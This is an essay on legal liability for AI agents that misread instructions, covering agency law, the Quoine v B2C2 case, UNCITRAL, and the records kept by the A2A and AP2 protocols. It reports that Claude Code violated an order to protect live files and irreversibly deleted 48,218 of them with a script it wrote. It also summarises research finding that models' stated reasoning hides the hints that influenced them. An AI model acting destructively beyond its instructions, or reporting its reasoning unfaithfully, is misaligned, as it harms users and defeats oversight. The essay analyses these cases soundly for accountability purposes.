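A court can ask a pharmacist what he took a prescription to mean and whether he had any doubts. Many rules for human agents depend on the answers, because the rules protect an agent who honestly acts on a reasonable reading of an instruction. An AI agent can also explain what it did, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the explanation is true. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes what such a system "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, as an open scientific question.

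### Who owes the duties

The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It describes programs as "at present" tools of the people who use them. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that "at present" leaves room for change and that the Restatement cites only one article in support. Some scholars would apply agency law to software that someone uses as they would use a human agent. Others think this would complicate matters for no benefit.

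For now, Dana's booking AI has no legal duty to her. Any duties belong to the companies that supply and run the AI agents in her chain, so a bad hand-off between two agents matters most in law when different companies are responsible for them. If one company runs both the orchestrator and its sub-agents, it can hardly defend itself against a customer by proving that its own orchestrator wrote a bad instruction. The customer doesn't need to know which agent failed, though the company's engineers still do.

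The sugar rule also works differently when the delegate has no money to lose. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery but spends $150. The agent may have to pay the extra $50. Nobody can collect $50 from a program, so if the sugar rule excuses a program's misreading, it excuses the company that supplied the program.

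It's easier to find a substitute for the agent's good faith. In another of their examples, a shopping AI finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. A court could look at the deal and at how the company had set up the software, without needing to know what the AI believed.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on whose knowledge counts when software acts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that ran with very little human attention. On 19 April 2017, the program sold about 309 ether to two other traders at about 10 bitcoins per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

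The trouble had started six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make matching changes to its own trading program. That program normally placed most of the offers that kept the exchange supplied with prices. It could no longer get prices from elsewhere, so it stopped making new offers, and the old ones gradually ran out.

The two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software calculated from the few remaining offers that the traders might be unable to repay, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. No safeguard stopped the purchases when that price became absurd.

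The best available price came from B2C2. Its program usually worked out prices from other offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoins when there were too few of these. He added this fallback to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in strange conditions.

Both programs followed their instructions correctly. Quoine's software had an instruction with no price limit, and B2C2's had one that made sense only as a safeguard. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a completed order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

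### The programmer or the reasonable trader

Quoine argued that the sales were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. A mistake by one side rarely undoes a contract unless the other side knew about it, or should have known and behaved badly. Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for four of the five judges, considered the programmer's state of mind. He asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever take his fallback price, and whether Boonen had set out to profit from such mistakes. The relevant period ran from the programming until the sale, so a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to exploit it gets no protection.

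Boonen had not done this. He thought a sale at 10 bitcoins was unlikely, had not considered traders with loans, and did not know that Quoine's program had failed. Menon also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the sale. The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the sale.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told the circumstances of the trades. He had good evidence in an email Boonen sent Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it showed that anyone who saw the trades would recognise an error at once. Menon considered the email too late to matter, and took it as a sign that Boonen had not planned to exploit a mistake.

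Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades because nobody had shown that undoing them would harm B2C2 or a third party. He accepted that Quoine had been careless, but did not think this justified giving B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars.

The majority's best reply is that the traders chose to let programs bind them and reserved no right to review the results, so a court that reviews the price afterwards gives the losing side a protection it never bargained for. But Mance's test would rescue someone only from a trade that nobody could explain except as an error, not from an ordinary bad trade. His result seems fairer on these facts.

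Quoine could also have avoided the dispute with better terms. It had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of their contract.

### Why a language model is harder

Menon's test works because Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoins. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court could trace the sale to a human decision, Boonen's, and ask why he made it. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

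Nobody at an AI company decides in advance how a model should read "arrival on or before 12 March, lowest fare". The model interprets the message when it receives it. A company can make a model's answers more repeatable, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because no person would have chosen the answer.

It is also unclear who would count as the programmer. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on American agency law, points out that the companies that train and host a model, the developers of the application and the users all shape what an AI agent does. In a long chain, the closest equivalent to a programmer may be the orchestrator that wrote the instruction, but it has no human state of mind to examine either.

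A court that required someone to have foreseen the misreading would therefore rarely find such a person. Companies would be held liable less often when their software was less predictable, which is the wrong incentive.

Part of the majority's approach could still be useful. The judges asked whether Boonen foresaw the type of mistake, not its exact details, and they counted knowledge gained while the program was running. Suppose the booking company's records show that its AI keeps choosing flights that land hours too late for the traveller's purpose. If the company changes nothing, a court could reasonably hold it responsible for the next such booking, even if no employee saw Dana's order. But this wouldn't help the first customer harmed by a new kind of misreading.

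### Judging what the AI did

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would judge AI programs by standards of reasonable conduct instead of looking for a state of mind. The law already holds people to such standards whatever they were thinking. The people and companies that use the programs would bear the responsibility. In general, nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI.

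The travel company would be responsible for its AI booking Dana's flight if a human clerk would have been careless to book it. Ayres and Balkin treat the maker of a language model more like the manufacturer of a product, and ask whether the maker took reasonable care in design, training and testing. Even a carefully designed model will sometimes misread an instruction. The maker might not be at fault for that, but the travel company could still owe its customer a refund.

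They also expect users to take reasonable care over their prompts. They make this point about defamation, where a user might publish a false accusation that a model invented, but it also applies to delegation. A business that gives an AI a hopelessly vague order should probably bear some of the loss.

None of this requires making an AI a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, and think this would serve the practical purposes of personhood without granting it. Shruti Rajagopalan also calls personhood neither necessary nor sufficient, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations and other legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace, but an AI agent may have nobody in that position.

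### Borrowing from agency law

Agency law is attractive because it already deals with incomplete instructions. Kolt uses it as a guide to the problems of AI agents, without claiming that it applies to them. Under the Restatement, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the test as what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would do. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them more likely to ask for clarification.

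The test can still leave hard cases. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An order for groceries normally implies that the agent should look for a good price. But if bird flu has made eggs scarce, the agent has to weigh a high price against returning without a staple food. Someone who needs eggs for a wedding cake would decide differently from someone who wanted an omelette, so this is a good time for the agent to ask.

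Agency law also has a gap that would benefit companies that use AI agents. A principal can often avoid a contract by showing that the agent exceeded its authority, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the usual ways to escape liability. When the agent is human, the other party may be able to sue the agent instead. If a company could disown a purchase because its AI had misread the order, the seller might have nobody to sue. The gap is only partial, because a principal can sometimes be liable for harm to outsiders even when the agent departed from instructions, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains.

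Critics doubt that the comparison can go much further. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On the legal website Jotwell, a reviewer of Kolt's article asks whether talk of disloyalty just disguises "sloppy prompts, or simply bad programming". Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that present agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

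A program probably can't be loyal in the way a solicitor can, but a court can use the rule about reasonable readings without the rest of agency law. It only has to compare what the AI did with what the instruction and the circumstances called for.

### The United Nations model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The law is a template that countries can enact, and it covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those with fixed rules. UNCITRAL (2025), the commission's published text and guide, describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality.

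Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited can help identify that person. This makes it much harder for a company to disown a purchase by blaming its AI.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two things are true:

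- The person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Quoine might have done better under this rule. The borrowers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and most traders would have realised that. But article 8 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, so B2C2 would have pointed to the "irreversible" clause. It would also have argued that Boonen could not have known about trades made overnight. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish the state of mind behind an automated action but left the matter to judges, so Menon and Mance could have the same disagreement under the model law.

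The model law settles less of Dana's case. The airline sold an ordinary seat on a late flight and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the purchase would stand. Her complaint is against the companies whose AI agents handled her request, and UNCITRAL leaves claims against the providers of such systems to other laws.

Contracts could fill some of that gap. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out terms drafted for the European Law Institute. The version of 28 May 2026 was a working draft that the institute had not approved, and it covers dealings between businesses, not consumers like Dana. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would have a federal agency identify technical standards for authentication between AI agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's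 *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Authentication can help show whose agent placed an order, but not whether the agent understood the order correctly.

### What a reasonable AI delegate would be

A court that judges the AI's conduct still needs a standard to compare it with. One option is the conduct of a competent human doing the same job. This fits the principle that customers should not get less care because a company has replaced its staff with software. Courts also have long experience of judging human professionals such as brokers and pharmacists.

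But people and AI agents are good at different things. A busy clerk might be excused for not discovering that Lisbon has two Hotel Centrals, while an AI can check in seconds. The imagined human should therefore have the same information, tools and time as the AI. This can make the standard stricter than the one a real clerk would face. It would also make the standard fairer to a sub-agent that received only part of the task, because the imagined human would see only that part too.

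A typical AI model of the same date would be a more realistic comparison. This standard would not require abilities that no developer has achieved, and it would become stricter as models improve. A court could also apply it by giving the instruction to many models and counting how many interpret it each way.

This standard would make a failing acceptable because it is common. Most of the models in the *Ambig-SWE* experiments went ahead with incomplete instructions unless someone strongly encouraged them to ask. A company could therefore defend a careless guess by showing that its competitors' products guess too. But a company that uses AI for a job no current model can do safely has made a poor choice, and Ayres and Balkin would count the decision to use AI among the things the law should regulate.

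The skills that the vendor advertised could also set the standard. The customer paid for those skills, and holding vendors to them gives vendors a reason to describe their products honestly. A company that promises expert business travel planning should be responsible if its AI ignores office hours, while a company that sells only a ticketing service has promised less.

Advertisements make a poor minimum standard, though. They are often vague, the vendor can disclaim their promises in the small print, and other people in the chain may never have seen them. A patient who receives the wrong drug shouldn't have a weaker claim because the pharmacy's software supplier advertised its product modestly.

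The best starting point is probably what a competent human would do with the same information, tools and time. Advertised skills should be able to raise that standard but not lower it. In Dana's case, much would depend on what the booking company had offered to do. A ticket-desk clerk given only a date and a price preference could reasonably sell the cheapest seat, but a clerk at a business travel firm would probably mention that the flight landed at 23:35 and that an earlier one cost £31 more.

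## Task logs and signed mandates: what records can show about how an instruction was read

To compare an AI agent with a competent human who has the same information, a court must first establish what information the agent had. Logs can omit much of this, as an incident in September 2026 shows. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. This is the developer's own account, and the post has since disappeared from Reddit.

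The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the mirror, a test copy of the project.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live files. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the agent found it could not update the mirror with the existing script, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That script followed the junctions and emptied the live folders. It also damaged the project's local Git history, which might have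 allowed the developer to restore the files, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent then wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

### What the deletion log leaves open

The script logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. If so, the agent violated a clear instruction to leave the originals alone. The agent also wrote the script, so it chose the method.

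The instruction and the log don't show whether the agent should have known about the junctions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated them as real folders. That explains the deletion, but whether the agent was careless depends on what it had seen. Deleting through the junctions was a serious lapse if the agent had listed the mirror's contents and the list marked 614 entries as junctions. The lapse was smaller if the list showed them as plain folders, though the agent still had good reason to check for links, since it was about to delete files permanently and had orders to protect the originals.

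The deletion log would be the same in both cases, but a full record of the session, with every command and its output, could show which one happened. The agent's apology doesn't help much, because it came after the script had finished and shows only what the agent could work out by then.

InternetUA, citing a bot's summary of the Reddit discussion, reported that users overwhelmingly blamed the developer for ignoring basic good practice. A backup elsewhere would have reduced the loss, so the lack of one is relevant to how the loss should be divided. But it doesn't help decide who misread what, because it neither made the instruction unclear nor caused the deletion.

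### What an A2A record contains

When agents belong to different companies, the record depends partly on the format the agents use to communicate. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for passing jobs between agents. The table draws on a summary of version 0.3 at skills.sh and a sample agent card for version 1.0 from the Agentic AI Foundation.

| Part of the record | What it holds | What it can show about a reading |
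|---|---|---|
| Message | One turn of the exchange, as text, files or structured data | The exact instruction, and any question or restatement |
| Task | The job and its current state | When the delegate started, paused and finished |
| "Input-required" state | A pause until the delegator supplies something | That the delegate noticed it needed more |
| Artifact | The output of the task | What the delegate took the job to be, judging by what it produced |
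| Agent card | The agent's skills, with descriptions, examples and accepted formats | What the delegator could expect of it |

Each message has a label for its sender, either "user" or "agent". In a chain, the "user" is whoever sent the job, so the booking AI's record of Dana's flight would label the travel agent's AI as the user. Someone who didn't know this might think Dana herself had asked for "arrival on or before 12 March, lowest fare".

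The input-required state is useful in a dispute about whether the delegate should have asked a question. If the booking AI had paused before paying, the record would show that it noticed a gap, and the accompanying message should show what it asked. The absence of a pause is much weaker evidence that it noticed no gap.

A2A has no field for a restatement of the task or for the delegate's assumptions. A delegate can put either in an ordinary message, but the basic format does not require it. Messages can also be harder to recover than results. Google Cloud's technical reference *Package a2a.v1* lists an operation for fetching a task later, but messages can only be sent or streamed. Unless the task's history includes the message or one of the companies kept a copy, the result may be available without the instruction that produced it.

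The agent card is more useful if someone saves a copy on the day of the job, because the company can rewrite it afterwards. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* makes the agent's version a required field, which would help anyone rerunning the failed task with the same software. The skill descriptions can contain very little detail, though. "Say hi" is the description of the only skill on the Agentic AI Foundation's sample card.

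The largest gap in the record is there by design, because A2A lets agents work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This protects trade secrets and probably makes companies more willing to connect their agents, but the delegator's record may therefore contain very little of what the delegate could see.

### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates signed evidence of what a buyer authorised. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, for version 0.2, describes two kinds of mandate, which are digital documents signed so that any later change can be detected. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

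If the buyer is present, she sees the finished order and approves it. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she approves "open" mandates, which contain limits such as a maximum price. When the agent finds an order that fits those limits, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key.

Before a buyer leaves an agent to shop alone, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants it to buy, and she must approve this, for instance with a fingerprint. This gives her a chance to catch a mistake while it is still easy to correct. She gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code so that a language model can't change what it displays.

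However, the signed mandate does not preserve that restatement in ordinary language. In the first version of AP2, announced in September 2025, the intent mandate had a place for "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in its own words. FARIGATE, which documents software for checking agents' payments, warns that version 0.2 differs from the intent, cart and payment mandates that the press described. The new mandates list constraints, and none of the standard constraints contains the buyer's words or the agent's paraphrase.

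In one of AP2's own examples, a buyer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 has a standard constraint for the price but none for "close to the main stage", so the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. If the buyer later complains that row 40 was not close, the mandate will show that row 40 was on the list, but not what she had asked for.

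Developers can define further constraints, such as a latest landing time, if they also supply a rule for testing them. But a program that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is a sensible precaution, but it means Dana's deadline would work only with airlines whose software could check it.

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, excludes from its scope how an agent works out what the user wants. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protection for the business and the payment mandate as protection for the funds, so neither is mainly meant to preserve the buyer's request.

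### Dana's ticket in a dispute

Suppose Dana's assistant buys her ticket itself under AP2 while she is busy. It repeats her request back as "one economy seat to Lisbon, arriving by Friday 12 March, for up to £180", and she approves. The open checkout mandate names the airline and lists three acceptable tickets. Two are for Thursday flights, and the third is for the flight that lands at 23:35 on Friday. The open payment mandate sets the £180 limit.

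The assistant buys the Friday ticket because it is £31 cheaper. The airline's software confirms that the ticket is on the list, and the payment companies confirm that the price is within the limit. Dana misses her 9 a.m. meeting and asks her card company for a refund.

The card company can get the checkout mandate and its receipt from the airline or the assistant's company, and the payment mandate and its receipt from a company that handled the payment. It repeats the original checks and recalculates the hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that change if the document is altered even slightly. If the hashes match, the mandates and receipts all belong to the order the airline signed. According to AP2, they can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

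The airline should win easily, since it sold a ticket that Dana's mandate allowed. If the assistant had bought a ticket for £240, or one that was not on the list, the checks should have failed, and the card company could find out who had let the purchase through. Mandates are good evidence when an agent breaks a clear limit in this way.

Dana's complaint against the assistant's company is harder to settle, because the card company would have to decide whether the Friday flight belonged on the list. AP2 describes each acceptable item only by an identifier and a title. If the title was "London–Lisbon, Fri 12 March, arrives 23:35", Dana had a chance to notice the problem, and her complaint is weaker. If it was just "London–Lisbon, Fri 12 March", she approved the same ambiguity as in her original request. With either title, the mandate doesn't show that the assistant could see the meeting in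 her calendar.

If the assistant had passed the job to a travel agent's AI and then to a booking AI, as in the original chain, the mandates might cover even less. Delegating mandates from one shopping agent to another is outside the scope of version 0.2, which also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how a card company should use it.

*Agents of Commerce*, an article about the earlier design, said a payment processor could consult the mandates to see which party was accountable for an incorrect purchase. That is plausible when an order was altered or a limit was broken, but too optimistic when an instruction was misread. AP2's documentation more modestly promises "supporting evidence" to help payment networks establish who is accountable.

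In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a related system called Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. It is meant to link a shopper's identity, instructions and completed purchase in one tamper-resistant record, while showing each company only the information it needs. In a dispute like Dana's, the record's usefulness would depend on what it stored as her instructions. A reviewer could judge the assistant's reading from her original request, "get me to Lisbon cheaply by Friday", but a list of three acceptable tickets would show only the result of that reading.

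### The records a fair judgment needs

A reviewer needs the eight records in the table to judge whether a delegate read its instruction reasonably. A2A and AP2 can supply some of them, but neither guarantees the full set.

| Record | The dispute it would help settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The exact instruction received | Did the delegate depart from the words? | A limit of £180 and a ticket for £240 |
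| The instruction one hop earlier | Did the delegator change the meaning when passing it on? | "Experts" before the coded cable to Batavia |
| What the delegate could see | Should it have noticed a problem? | A folder list that did or did not mark the junctions |
| Its restatement of the task | Did the delegator have a fair chance to correct it? | "Arriving by Friday 12 March" |
| Its assumptions | Did it fill a gap knowingly, and on what basis? | Taking a novel's title for a song's |
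| Its questions and the answers | Did it ask the right person about the right thing? | A nurse who didn't say she meant to inject a drug |
| Its advertised skills on that day | How much could the delegator expect? | Business travel planning, or only ticket sales |
| Its actions, with times | What did it do, and could anyone have stopped it? | 55,550 deletions in the script's log |

A delegate usually doesn't see the instruction its delegator received, so each delegator has to keep both the instruction it received and the one it sent. An identifier shared by the whole chain would help a reviewer put these copies together, especially if the companies involved don't know one another.

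If a company can keep only part of the record, it should start with the exact instruction and what the delegate could see. Those are enough to test how other delegates read the same instruction, without relying on the original agent's own account.

### When the agent explains itself

A log can include the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Experiments give good reason to doubt that this text accurately records how the model reached its decision.

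In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations were plausible but hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose what influenced their answers more often, but a court would need evidence of that for the particular model before relying on its explanations.

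Stated reasoning is still worth keeping, partly because it can count against the delegate. Suppose the booking AI wrote, "The traveller may have a morning meeting, but the instruction asks for the lowest fare." Its company could then hardly argue that nobody would have thought of the meeting. If the reasoning never mentions the hour, the omission is much weaker evidence that the AI didn't consider it, because models often leave out things that influenced them.

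Reasoning the AI recorded before the purchase is also better evidence than an explanation it gives after Dana complains, because the complaint reveals what went wrong and may influence the explanation. Investigators should compare both with what the AI did. If the AI reports looking for a refundable fare but its search excluded them, the search is better evidence.

### A valid signature on an unclear order

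A signature can show which key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the signer understood it. AP2's documentation, for example, defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but the sample below the definition sets it at 100.50. Another sample fits the definition, with a limit of 20000, or $200, for shoes that cost $199. A developer who followed the first sample might write 100 to mean $100, while a program that followed the definition would treat it as $1, and the signature would be valid either way.

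The signature may not be the buyer's, because AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the buyer consents in its app. The buyer then doesn't need a separate digital credential, but sellers have to trust the company. If Dana disputed what she had approved, the assistant's company would be offering its own signature as evidence against her.

Even a restatement that the buyer approved can be as vague as the original request. In one of AP2's samples, the buyer sees an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" with its quantity, price and total. Someone who wanted a female rabbit could approve this without learning the animal's sex. With the same four columns, Dana would see the price of her flight but not its arrival time, unless the item's name included it. A useful restatement includes whatever the buyer would be upset to discover later, and an agent can only include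 that if it has some idea of why the buyer wants the item.

### Privacy, secrecy and delay

A record of everything Dana's assistant could see would include her calendar and probably many of her messages, some from people who never agreed to have them recorded. AP2 is designed to share as little as possible and to protect the content of users' conversations with their agents. An agent must show each seller only the parts of a mandate that the seller needs to check, so the airline would see the ticket it sold but not the two Thursday alternatives. The trusted surface can also add decoy hashes to disguise how many options are hidden.

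This protects Dana's privacy, since a list of alternatives could reveal her plans and how much she was willing to pay. But the list is also useful evidence. Two Thursday flights on it would suggest that the assistant knew arriving on Thursday might matter. Somebody has to keep the complete mandate, and this would often be the assistant's company, which has an interest in the dispute. If the company lost the hidden parts, nobody could recover them from the hashes, because AP2 adds random data to prevent guessing.

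Companies also have secrets to protect. A full record of what the booking AI saw would include its standing instructions, which might reveal to competitors, and to Dana's lawyer, a deal to favour a particular airline.

As a compromise, the booking company could keep the full record and send the travel agent only a hash of it at the time of purchase. In a dispute, the company would show the record to a neutral examiner, who could use the hash to check that nobody had edited it. This check wouldn't reveal anything the company had left out from the start, and the company could still refuse to produce the record. To discourage refusal, the contract could require the disputed point to be decided against whichever party withholds its records.

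Asking for approval also takes time. An AI can restate a task to another AI in seconds, but a person may not answer for hours. If a seller is unsure what an order means, AP2 lets it bring the buyer back to confirm, but the concert tickets may be gone by then. People who receive too many such requests may also start approving them without reading, and their approval would then be poor evidence that they understood what they approved.

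Fuller records and more confirmations would be reasonable when more is at stake, but the size of a job is a poor guide to the risk. The developer's eleventh repair probably looked much like the ten before it. It would be better to base these requirements on the kind of action the agent is about to take. Before any permanent deletion or non-refundable payment, the agent would restate what it is about to do and save a copy of what it can see. Claude Code would then have had to list the folders it was about to empty before running its script, and a list that showed where each one led would have included the live project.
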